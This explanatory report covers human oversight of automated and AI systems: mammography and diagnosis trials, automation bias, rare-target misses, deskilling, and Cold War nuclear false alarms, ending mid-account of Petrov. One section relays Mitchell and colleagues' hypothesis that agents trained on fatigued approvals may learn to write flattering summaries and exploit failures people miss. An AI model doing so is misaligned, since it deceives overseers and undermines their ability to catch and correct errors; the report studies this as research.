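The Swedish MASAI trial tested a different division of work with real patients. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. Scans that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those that scored 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

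Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this system or to standard double reading. The Lancet published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson.

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
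| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. They include cancers that the radiologists missed and some that grew quickly afterwards. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. The higher detection rate is firmer evidence of a benefit, and it came without extra false alarms. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the system also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

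This large randomised trial in a national screening programme, which measured what happened to patients over two years, is the best evidence so far that people and AI can work well together on an important decision. It shows that radiologists with this AI do at least as well as two radiologists without it. Because the trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, it cannot show how much the radiologists added to what the AI would have found by itself. It also cannot separate the benefit of sorting the scans from the benefit of marking suspicious areas.

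### What separates successes from failures

Relative skill was the strongest predictor in the 2024 analysis, but some newer experiments do not fit the pattern. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, clinicians diagnosed cases with conventional resources or with an AI that gave either the first or the second opinion. *AI-Based EMG Reporting* compared doctors working alone, doctors using AI, and the AI alone in writing reports on electrical tests of nerves and muscles. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced trivia players formed teams with AI agents in tournaments. The table lists these experiments alongside the hotel review and bird studies.

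| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnosing cases | 75% | 87% | 82% to 85% |
| Nerve and muscle reports (score) | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Trivia | about a third | about three quarters (best agent) | 81.7% |

The nerve and muscle reports show why it matters which comparison a study makes. The AI did not help the doctors, but a hospital that wanted to use the AI would have needed a doctor involved to get good reports rather than poor ones. A person who is clearly better than a weak AI can protect patients from it even if the AI contributes nothing.

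In the diagnosis trial, the AI outperformed the clinicians. Clinicians who used it scored slightly below the AI alone, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) also found no significant difference between doctors with AI and the AI alone, although its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a substantial difference in either direction. In tasks like these, a doctor's review did not clearly harm or improve accuracy.

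The trivia result breaks the pattern, because the teams beat the best AI even though it was far better than the people. The questions explain much of this. Their writers targeted each side's weaknesses, using obscure facts that people struggle to recall and cultural references or wordplay that AI models tend to misread. Each side therefore knew things the other did not, perhaps more so than in ordinary work. The procedure probably helped too. Players had to agree on an answer before they saw suggestions from two AI agents, so they could compare those suggestions with their own. In 5.5% of cases, they reached a correct answer that neither they nor the agents had started with.

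Even these players had trouble knowing whom to believe. When they disagreed with the agents, the agents' stated confidence barely indicated who was right. If one agent supported a team's wrong first answer, the team passed up a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time.

One way around this is to combine human and AI answers instead of asking a person to choose. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only one kind, because their errors differed and tended to cancel out. Pooling does not always help, since the rules for combining answers in the previous section's experiment on safety questions did not produce a similar gain. It also changes the person's role, because a doctor in the pool contributes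 one opinion among several and cannot veto the result.

Distinct knowledge matters for AI agents too. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person worked with a lead AI agent and several specialised sub-agents. The person detected 12% of the sub-agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third. These rates are low, though the agents were checking one another and had often found the problem already. In one valuable catch, the measurements had drifted towards one type of material structure at the expense of another, and the person's remark led the agents to find and correct a bias in their data collection.

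The evidence on dividing the work is promising but limited. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance, and their average gain (0.22) could be due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, combinations that divided the work did better than those that did not. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that dividing the work may not have caused the difference, since studies that do so may also differ in other ways. MASAI and the radiology calculation also support dividing the work. Both use AI to indicate which cases need more human attention, which it can often do even when people are poor at correcting its answer to a given case.

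AI can also make checking easier. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who review requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant does not respond. The assistant supplied citations with its answers. People who used it were faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate than people without it, and they made 62% fewer errors on one requirement, the balance of the debt. Improving on people alone is the easier of the two tests, but the citations gave reviewers something to check the answers against, which the Swiss students did not have.

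### Errors too rare for the laboratory

Participants in the Swiss experiment could lose at most a 15-franc bonus for a bad prediction. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that research on oversight relies heavily on controlled studies that use mostly artificial checking tasks and proxies for the outcomes that matter. These experiments cannot show whether people would be more careful when a life depends on them or more afraid to overrule the machine.

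These studies also contain too few decisions for us to learn much about disasters. The group that could adjust its estimates made 3,680 predictions. If a machine made a catastrophic error once in 10,000 decisions, an experiment of that size would probably include none. Even MASAI, with more than 100,000 participants, was too small to establish whether a 12% fall in interval cancers was real.

Many of the experiments in the 2024 analysis also measured only overall accuracy, which ignores that some errors are more serious than others, a difference the previous section's table took into account. For fields such as radiology and bail decisions, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend judging systems by how likely each kind of error is and how serious it would be.

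## Why do capable people miss a machine's mistakes?

Many of the people in the last section's experiments knew their work well, and some still let through errors they could have caught. Psychologists were studying this problem long before modern AI, mostly in cockpits, control rooms and X-ray departments. They have found several causes, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

### Letting the aid do the watching

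The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied automation bias in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. They steered with a joystick and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding to them. The aid stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

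Without the aid, students missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events. With it, they missed 2.44, so they caught about 59%. They also followed 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, catching about 35%, although the correct information was on the same screen.

The aid was still worth having, because students who had it handled 88.7 of the 100 events correctly, against 83.7 for those without it. They did better on the 88 events where the aid worked (83.0 correct against 71.9) but far worse on the 12 where it failed (5.6 against 11.8). An employer who looked only at the total would see an improvement and not notice that the staff had become poor at catching the aid's errors.

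The students estimated that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time, so blind faith in the machine does not explain the result. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

Professional pilots make these errors too. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly change how they performed. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but this came from a post hoc analysis, and they may have been more careful people anyway. Pilots were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. A reviewer's sincere report of having checked is therefore weak evidence that they did.

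### Long watches and rare faults

People can also lose attention when they have no aid to rely on. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem for Britain's Royal Air Force, whose radar operators had to watch for hours for faint signs of submarines. He asked people to watch a pointer moving round a blank dial in equal steps and report the occasional double step. In a two-hour session, they missed noticeably more double steps after the first half-hour, even though the task was easy and they were trying. The Uber test driver who looked away from the road had a similar job with more distractions.

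Rarity makes people miss things even in a short session. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies how people search for things by eye, describes two experiments in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. In the first, volunteers looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage. They missed about 20% of the weapons when half the bags contained one, and about 40% when only 2% did. In the second, Wolfe and colleagues added 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 that did not to the normal work of a Boston hospital, one or two a week over nine months. Radiologists there missed 30% of the cancers. A group who read all 100 in one session, where half the cases showed cancer, missed 12%.

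Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for decisions of this kind, shows why people might behave this way. Let *p* be the share of images that contain a target. To keep the total cost of errors as low as possible, a searcher should report a target only if the evidence is more probable with a target present than without one, by a factor of at least

((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

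If both errors are equally bad, the factor is 1 when half the images contain a target and 49 when 2% do. At 2%, the searcher is right to demand much stronger evidence, even though this leads to more misses. But if a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the factor returns to 1, and the searcher should be as willing to report a target as when targets are common. Radiologists know that a missed cancer is worse than a needless second look. Wolfe thinks this knowledge does not help them much, because people have little voluntary control over how they search.

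In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report that the rarity of targets alone can raise miss rates from 10% to 30% or 40%, and that radiologists and airport screeners show much the same pattern as novices. False alarms usually fall as misses rise. In several of the experiments they review, the effect was stronger, or appeared only, when people were told after each trial whether they had been right. Repeatedly being told that they were right to report nothing teaches people not to expect a target.

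When a machine's errors become rarer, a reviewer catches a smaller share of them but probably also overrides a smaller share of the machine's correct outputs. That is a bad trade if a miss does more harm than a false override. Most of this research concerns spotting objects in pictures, and it is less certain that the same rates apply to spotting a wrong figure in a loan file.

### An answer already on the screen

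Reviewers may accept wrong advice because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. If so, they should do better when they commit to their own answer before seeing the advice. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment, reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (npj Digital Medicine, November 2026).

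The 48 participants, whom the researchers call physicians, included 18 final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer before they heard the sound. The other half gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's and could change theirs. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but they set its accuracy to 90% on the first ten sounds, 60% on the next ten, then 50%, then zero. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

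Participants were right 81% of the time on the first ten sounds, compared with 90% for the AI. The AI was wrong about all of the last ten, so participants' 58% accuracy on those was also the share of its mistakes they caught. The answers people gave before seeing the AI's did not get significantly worse, so the sounds had not become harder. People gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones. Afterwards, six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed the decline.

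Answering first did not help as expected. On the last ten sounds, people who had answered first were right 52% of the time, about the same as a coin toss, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, that gap might disappear or reverse in another experiment.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants lost confidence in themselves faster than they lost trust in the AI. That is a sensible reaction in any single case. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time, believes that the AI is right 96% of the time, and thinks their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the odds that the AI is right are 0.96 × 0.20 to 0.04 × 0.80, or 6 to 1. But frequent disagreement is evidence of a fault. This physician should expect to disagree with a 96% accurate AI in about two cases out of ten, and would have disagreed with the broken one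 in eight. A physician concentrating on the next heart sound may not keep count of the disagreements, but a computer easily could.

The experiment compressed the decline into one sitting. In a hospital, it might take months and would probably be harder to notice. Real doctors would also see the patient in person and could consider other symptoms.

### The hardest cases and the least practice

The people in these experiments were able to catch the errors but did not. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can also take that ability away. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including the hardest part, taking over when the machine fails. The operator used to stay in practice by doing the routine work, but now mostly watches, and so loses both skill and a sense of what the system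 is doing. A more reliable machine makes this worse because the operator takes over less often and is less practiced each time.

Deskilling is the loss of ability through reliance on a machine. The best-known evidence for it in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI to mark suspected growths on the screen, then used it on some days and not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had an average of 27.6 years' experience, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients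 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, so something else may have caused the fall in detection. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the patients may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments missed. Detection fell most at the centres where it had started highest, as would be expected if their earlier figures were partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

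Deskilling may not be the whole explanation. Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before the AI was introduced, although that difference could be chance. Randomised trials have generally found that such tools raise detection, so the patients or the pace of work may also have changed.

A Norwegian trial points the other way. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after the team took it away. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

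| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly afterwards. The results make a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller one.

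Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The Polish effect, if AI caused it, may have been a temporary habit of relying on the marks on the screen. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. This matters because a habit might disappear soon after the AI is removed, while a lost skill takes retraining. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

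### Remedies aimed at the reviewer

Explaining an AI's reasoning can make reviewers worse at catching its mistakes. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people used an AI tool for skin conditions that explained itself in plain language. The explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. If those are percentage points, the explained advice still raises overall accuracy as long as the AI is right more than about 62% of the time. Physicians did not show this pattern, so the danger is greatest for reviewers who lack the knowledge to test an explanation. Explanations that point to something checkable, like the citations in the court experiment, will probably help more than fluent reasoning.

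Asking reviewers to form a view before seeing the AI's answer failed in the heart-sound experiment, although the trivia teams in the previous section used that order and did well. The teams had to argue out their answer among themselves, and they knew things that the AI did not. Perhaps people need that kind of support to keep their first answer when an AI confidently gives a different one. A hospital could make more use of first answers by recording them and sending disagreements with the AI to a second doctor, or by raising an alarm when doctors and the AI begin to differ more often. The first answers in the heart-sound experiment contained the evidence that the AI had failed, but nobody was comparing them with the AI's answers. Schlicker and colleagues also suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy doctor to detect a malfunction, because they can monitor many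 cases at once.

Warnings and reminders have a mixed record. In a second experiment, Skitka added the word "Verify" to every instruction from the flight aid, told some students that they must check each one, and gave some a co-pilot to help watch the gauges. None of these reduced errors. Teaching students about automation bias, including both kinds of error, cut the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59. It did not help them catch events that the aid failed to announce, which makes sense because they had no instruction to question. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, an exercise in judging when to trust a diagnostic AI did not improve accuracy among 20 Japanese physicians, but a study that small could easily miss a useful effect.

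Planting errors for people to find has better support. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and only one display in ten contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays, many or all of which contained a T, and gave feedback on each one, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare. Many other ideas had failed to solve the problem, including forcing people to wait before answering and showing them which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. Airports in many countries already add images of fake weapons to luggage scans, mainly to train and monitor staff.

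The benefit of planting targets is narrow, though. When Becker and colleagues used two targets, T and O, planting mostly one of them helped people find that one but helped much less with the other. Eye tracking showed that people were drawn to shapes like the planted ones and did not inspect more of the display. If an organisation plants copies of errors it already knows about, its reviewers will be no better prepared for new kinds of failure, and catching those is often the reason for having a person there. In earlier experiments by Wolfe's group, bursts of frequent targets also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

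To improve reviewers' performance, an organisation has to plant errors often and keep doing so, but this distorts the measured catch rate. Reviewers who meet a planted error every hour will catch more than they otherwise would. Measuring how they perform on an ordinary day requires planting errors as sparingly as Wolfe's team did in Boston.

Airlines and hospitals could respond to the problem Bainbridge described by scheduling regular practice without the machine. Doctors at the Polish centres got something close to this, though not by design. They worked without AI in 47% of examinations after it was introduced, and detection in those examinations still fell. If AI caused the fall, frequent unaided work did not prevent it. But there was no comparison group that used AI every day, so the practice may have prevented a larger fall.

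### Do AI agents wear down their overseers?

Mitchell and colleagues apply a stronger version of Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, commands and reports faster than a person can read them, so the person takes shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, assume that an agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. Approval fatigue makes this worse. Over time, people who no longer do the underlying work lose the knowledge they need to spot a bad plan, and newcomers may never acquire it.

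The last step is training, where developers use people's approvals as a sign that a system has done well. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward agents for confident summaries and simplified plans, which make the next overseer's job harder. An agent might also learn which failures people tend to miss. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and call for research into how much it happens.

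Their remedies include rotating staff between assisted and unassisted work, separating the reviewer from anyone who benefits from an approval, and watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. A reviewer who speeds up may be getting careless or getting better, and planted errors can help to tell which. Such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and an employer could use it for other purposes.

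One objection is that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned to judge search results. One reply is that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise as they happen. Another is that agents are changing too quickly for habits to settle. The first reply is fair, but rapid change could also help, since a better agent may make fewer errors that need catching, as long as the remaining ones are not much worse.

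Much of their evidence does not show that overseeing AI makes people worse at catching its mistakes. Studies of programmers taking shortcuts show that oversight is poor, but it may have been poor from the first day. An experiment that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI did not measure their ability to catch an agent's mistakes. To show that overseeing causes a decline, researchers would have to measure the same people over time and compare them with others who kept doing the work themselves. They could randomly assign programmers to supervise agents or write code for six months, then give both groups the same faulty programs to review.

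If the supervisors caught as many faults as the programmers, that would count heavily against the claim. Evidence that reviewing keeps people in practice would too, and it might, since a supervisor may see many more programs in a month than a programmer writes. If the decline vanished after a week of unaided work, the claim would still hold, but the problem would be much easier to fix. The Norwegian colonoscopy results already weigh against the idea that any long use of AI erodes skill. However, those doctors still guided the camera and inspected every bowel themselves, whereas a programmer who supervises agents may stop writing code altogether.

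## What did people do when nuclear warning systems gave false alarms?

During the Cold War, the early-warning systems of both superpowers repeatedly reported nuclear attacks that were not happening, and officers had to decide whether to believe them. Declassified documents let us follow some American alarms minute by minute. The Soviet record is less complete, because most of it comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. People recognised every alarm described here as false, though aircraft sometimes kept moving afterwards.

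### How a warning reached American officers

The United States used satellites to detect the heat of a missile's engine shortly after launch, and radars to track the missile later in flight. The two methods relied on different physical effects, so each could check the other. Two US senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), described in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* how four command posts shared the information. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command in Colorado, received data from every sensor, analysed it and sent the results to the Pentagon's command centre, a backup centre in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the nuclear bombers.

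Those three also had direct feeds from the satellites and from the newest radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles, so their duty officers could compare NORAD's analysis with some of the evidence behind it.

When something looked like a launch, officers discussed it by telephone at one of three levels. Duty officers held a missile display conference among themselves. A threat assessment conference brought in senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and began steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but by October 1980 nobody had called one.

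In the first half of 1980, officers held about twelve missile display conferences a day, the lowest level of conference. Of these, 2,159 were about harmless events or adjustments to the sensors, and 69 were about possible threats to North America. Officers held only four threat assessment conferences between the start of 1979 and the summer of 1980.

The duty officer at Strategic Air Command could send bomber crews to their aircraft without waiting for a conference, because bombers on the ground had little time to escape an attack. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and a submarine-launched one can take much less.

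### Alarms before June 1980

In October 1960 a new radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the system reported a missile attack. Officers quickly understood the mistake, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents.

Later alarms reached the White House through William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. In *Daily Report Item*, Odom (1978) described a seven-minute threat assessment conference that ended when NORAD found a computer mistake at one radar. That radar would have been among the last to detect an attack, so a real attack was very unlikely from the start.

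On 3 October 1979 the Pentagon woke Colonel Odom at four in the morning to report a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. Odom found the call "chilling" and wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). A radar had detected part of an old rocket falling out of orbit.

The alarm of 9 November 1979 was much larger. Data from a simulated attack entered NORAD's live warning system, which displayed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. The National Security Archive puts the total on the screens at 1,400. In an explanation for President Carter, forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed within a minute anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced. The satellites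 and radars were working normally and had detected no launch. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, which judged the warning false in less than six minutes, though the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says it took eight minutes.

The direct feeds were important because the display was convincing. According to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, it showed a massive strike on the American command system and nuclear forces, which is what officers expected a Soviet attack to look like. They had no reason to doubt the display until they compared it with the sensor data.

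Meanwhile, ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Accounts differ on what the nuclear forces did. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated a nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Forden writes that the crews of land-based missiles received a preliminary warning, which is compatible with Brown's account. Kimball (2019) contradicts Brown, writing that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the officers involved, but he also had a motive to reassure the president.

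According to the National Security Archive, test software was already running on NORAD's computers when its output somehow moved to the live display. The Archive therefore calls the usual story, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats that story. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

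Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter within a week. In a message the State Department has since published, he objected that, according to reports, nobody had told Carter or Defense Secretary Harold Brown about the alarm. Brown said the officers had settled the matter before they needed to involve the president.

Brown also wrote that new rules had eliminated the possibility of a repeat. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes how test data entered the live system twice more the following March. On 5 March, a computer at a radar site not yet in service treated a simulated target as real. The next day, an operator in Australia followed a wrong instruction and set a switch that sent test data out as real. NORAD recognised both errors at once, and no forces reacted. The organisers of the second test had given everyone involved 72 hours' notice and set up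 a telephone link between the centres, so the people who saw the false data already had an explanation for it.

### The night of 3 June 1980

A new fault first appeared on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the backup centre's display showed 9,000 for about as long. Nobody called a conference, but NORAD began a technical investigation.

Six days later the fault returned and lasted half an hour. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the night from declassified documents, which are inconsistent in places. The times below are in Eastern Daylight Time, with the hour taken from Hart and Goldwater and most of the minutes from NORAD's talking paper *3/6 June False Indications*.

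| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC's display shows two submarine-launched missiles, then 200 eighteen seconds later. |
| 02:27 | SAC's duty officer sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines. |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a launch. |
| About 02:29 | SAC's display has cleared. The crews shut down their engines but stay on board. |
| 02:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles. |
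| 02:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles. |
| 02:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference. Soon afterwards a display shows 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which have supposedly landed already. |
| 02:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false. |
| 02:49 | The Pentagon's duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference. |
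| 02:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off. |
| 02:54 | NORAD issues a formal "no". |
| 02:57 | The conference ends. |
| 02:58 | SAC ends its alert. |

According to Hart and Goldwater, SAC also called NORAD as soon as the missiles appeared, and NORAD replied that it had no sign of them. No other document mentions this call.

Near Washington, the president's command aircraft taxied into position for take-off. The submarine-launched missiles then disappeared from the Pentagon's screens, and the senior watch officer kept the plane on the ground, according to the fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated two days later. The Pacific aircraft took off because a threat assessment conference had begun. Hart and Goldwater put its take-off a few minutes later than the table does, after NORAD's final confirmation that there was no threat. Either way, it took off after NORAD had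 called the data false.

Air Force personnel told the senators' investigators that in June every command post had reached the same conclusion within minutes, for three reasons. The sensors showed no missiles, the numbers on the display did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce, and the numbers differed widely between command posts, which officers could discover by comparing screens over the telephone. In November the officers had only the first of these reasons.

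At 02:49, the duty officer raised the conference to a higher level. Hart and Goldwater accepted the explanation that this was a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The 2023 reconstruction calls that explanation far too generous, since NORAD had already reported twice that nothing was happening, or three times if the early telephone call took place. According to Brown's memo, the conference also requested a NORAD assessment, so the officer may have wanted a formal answer from someone with the authority to give it. The procedure for that level of conference included protective measures, so raising it put an aircraft in the air for several hours.

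The alarm may also have brought Brzezinski, the national security adviser, close to waking President Carter. The National Security Archive quotes a memoir in which Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, retells Brzezinski's account. Odom called Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report that about 250 Soviet missiles had been launched, then called back to say the number was 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to strike back, and told Odom to confirm that SAC was launching its planes. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

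In 2012 the Archive dated this call to 9 November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely. Forden puts the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m., and the numbers Gates remembered resemble those on the June displays. But Gates also blamed a training tape, which fits November, so the story may combine the two alarms. If the call was in June, Brzezinski believed the attack was real when the officers at the command posts did not. The officers could see the sensor displays, but Brzezinski had only Odom's reports.

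### A 46-cent chip

NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages to the other command posts. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. Investigators concluded that a failed 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared the messages was randomly turning some of the zeros into 2s. That explains readings such as 2, 200 and 2,020, but not the reading of 9,000 missiles on 28 May.

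The fault was downstream of NORAD's analysis of the sensor data, and NORAD's own screens received their information by another route. Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that no false data ever appeared on those screens. NORAD's officers were right that there was no attack, but they could not see what their system was sending to everyone else. By August, Brown had concluded in the Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980) that the alarm took longer to resolve because the people best qualified to analyse the discrepancy could not see it.

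### The same alarm three days later

After 3 June, NORAD installed software that was supposed to catch the error, and the command centres set up a permanent voice connection to warn each other of false displays. NORAD also restored its computers to their 3 June configuration, hoping to reproduce the fault and find its source.

On the afternoon of 6 June the fault recurred, and the new software did not detect it. SAC's display showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, the Pentagon's showed six and the backup centre's showed 2,020. In the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), Odom described the data as almost identical to those of three days earlier. Two minutes after the first display, SAC again sent crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

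This time NORAD gave its formal "no" three and a half minutes after the first false display, compared with 29 minutes on 3 June, and the Pentagon ended the conference without raising it to a higher level. Knowing about the fault and having the open telephone line probably helped. False numbers continued to appear for another ten minutes after the conference ended, and SAC did not end its alert until 17 minutes after the first false display.

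SAC's officers had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack. Brown explained that SAC did this even when it knew the data was ambiguous, because bombers caught on the ground would be lost. Hart and Goldwater thought the step prudent, and the engines could easily be shut down again. But on 6 June the warning came through a channel that had falsely reported missiles three days earlier, and the sensor displays in the same room showed none. The 2023 reconstruction finds the second alert hard to justify. SAC effectively conceded the point when it changed the instruction so that, under most conditions, the duty officer would compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds before sending anyone to an aircraft.

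NORAD also replaced the test message with one that contained no missile counts, and gave its officers a display that showed what they were sending to the other centres.

### Soviet alarms before Petrov

*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes a longer chain of command in the Soviet Union. A warning from a radar or satellite centre went to the command post of the early-warning army, then to the Air Defence Forces, and then to the General Staff, which could start the procedure for a nuclear response. Officers added their assessments along the way, although the system seems to have passed some alarms up automatically.

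In the mid-1970s a technical malfunction sent out a false order rather than a false warning. About thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which ran the land-based missiles, received an order to go on combat alert, a step that would have raised their readiness without launching anything. One centre obeyed and put its division on alert. The others recognised the order as an error and ignored it, even though standard procedure required them to follow it. Podvig does not explain how they knew it was an error.

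On 13 January 1978 a senior Communist Party official visited a radar site in the Far East. To demonstrate the equipment, the unit's commander put its working computer into training mode but did not warn any superiors. The computer simulated Chinese missiles on their way, which set off an alarm at every higher command centre, including the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the missiles were due to land. In March 1979 the system mistook an American missile path used for calibration for a real one. Nobody started the procedure for a retaliatory launch after either alarm.

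### Stanislav Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at Serpukhov-15, the command centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites. The satellite system had entered service only nine months earlier. Its computer reported that a missile had left the United States. A few minutes later it reported several more, which changed the signal to a "missile attack" warning.

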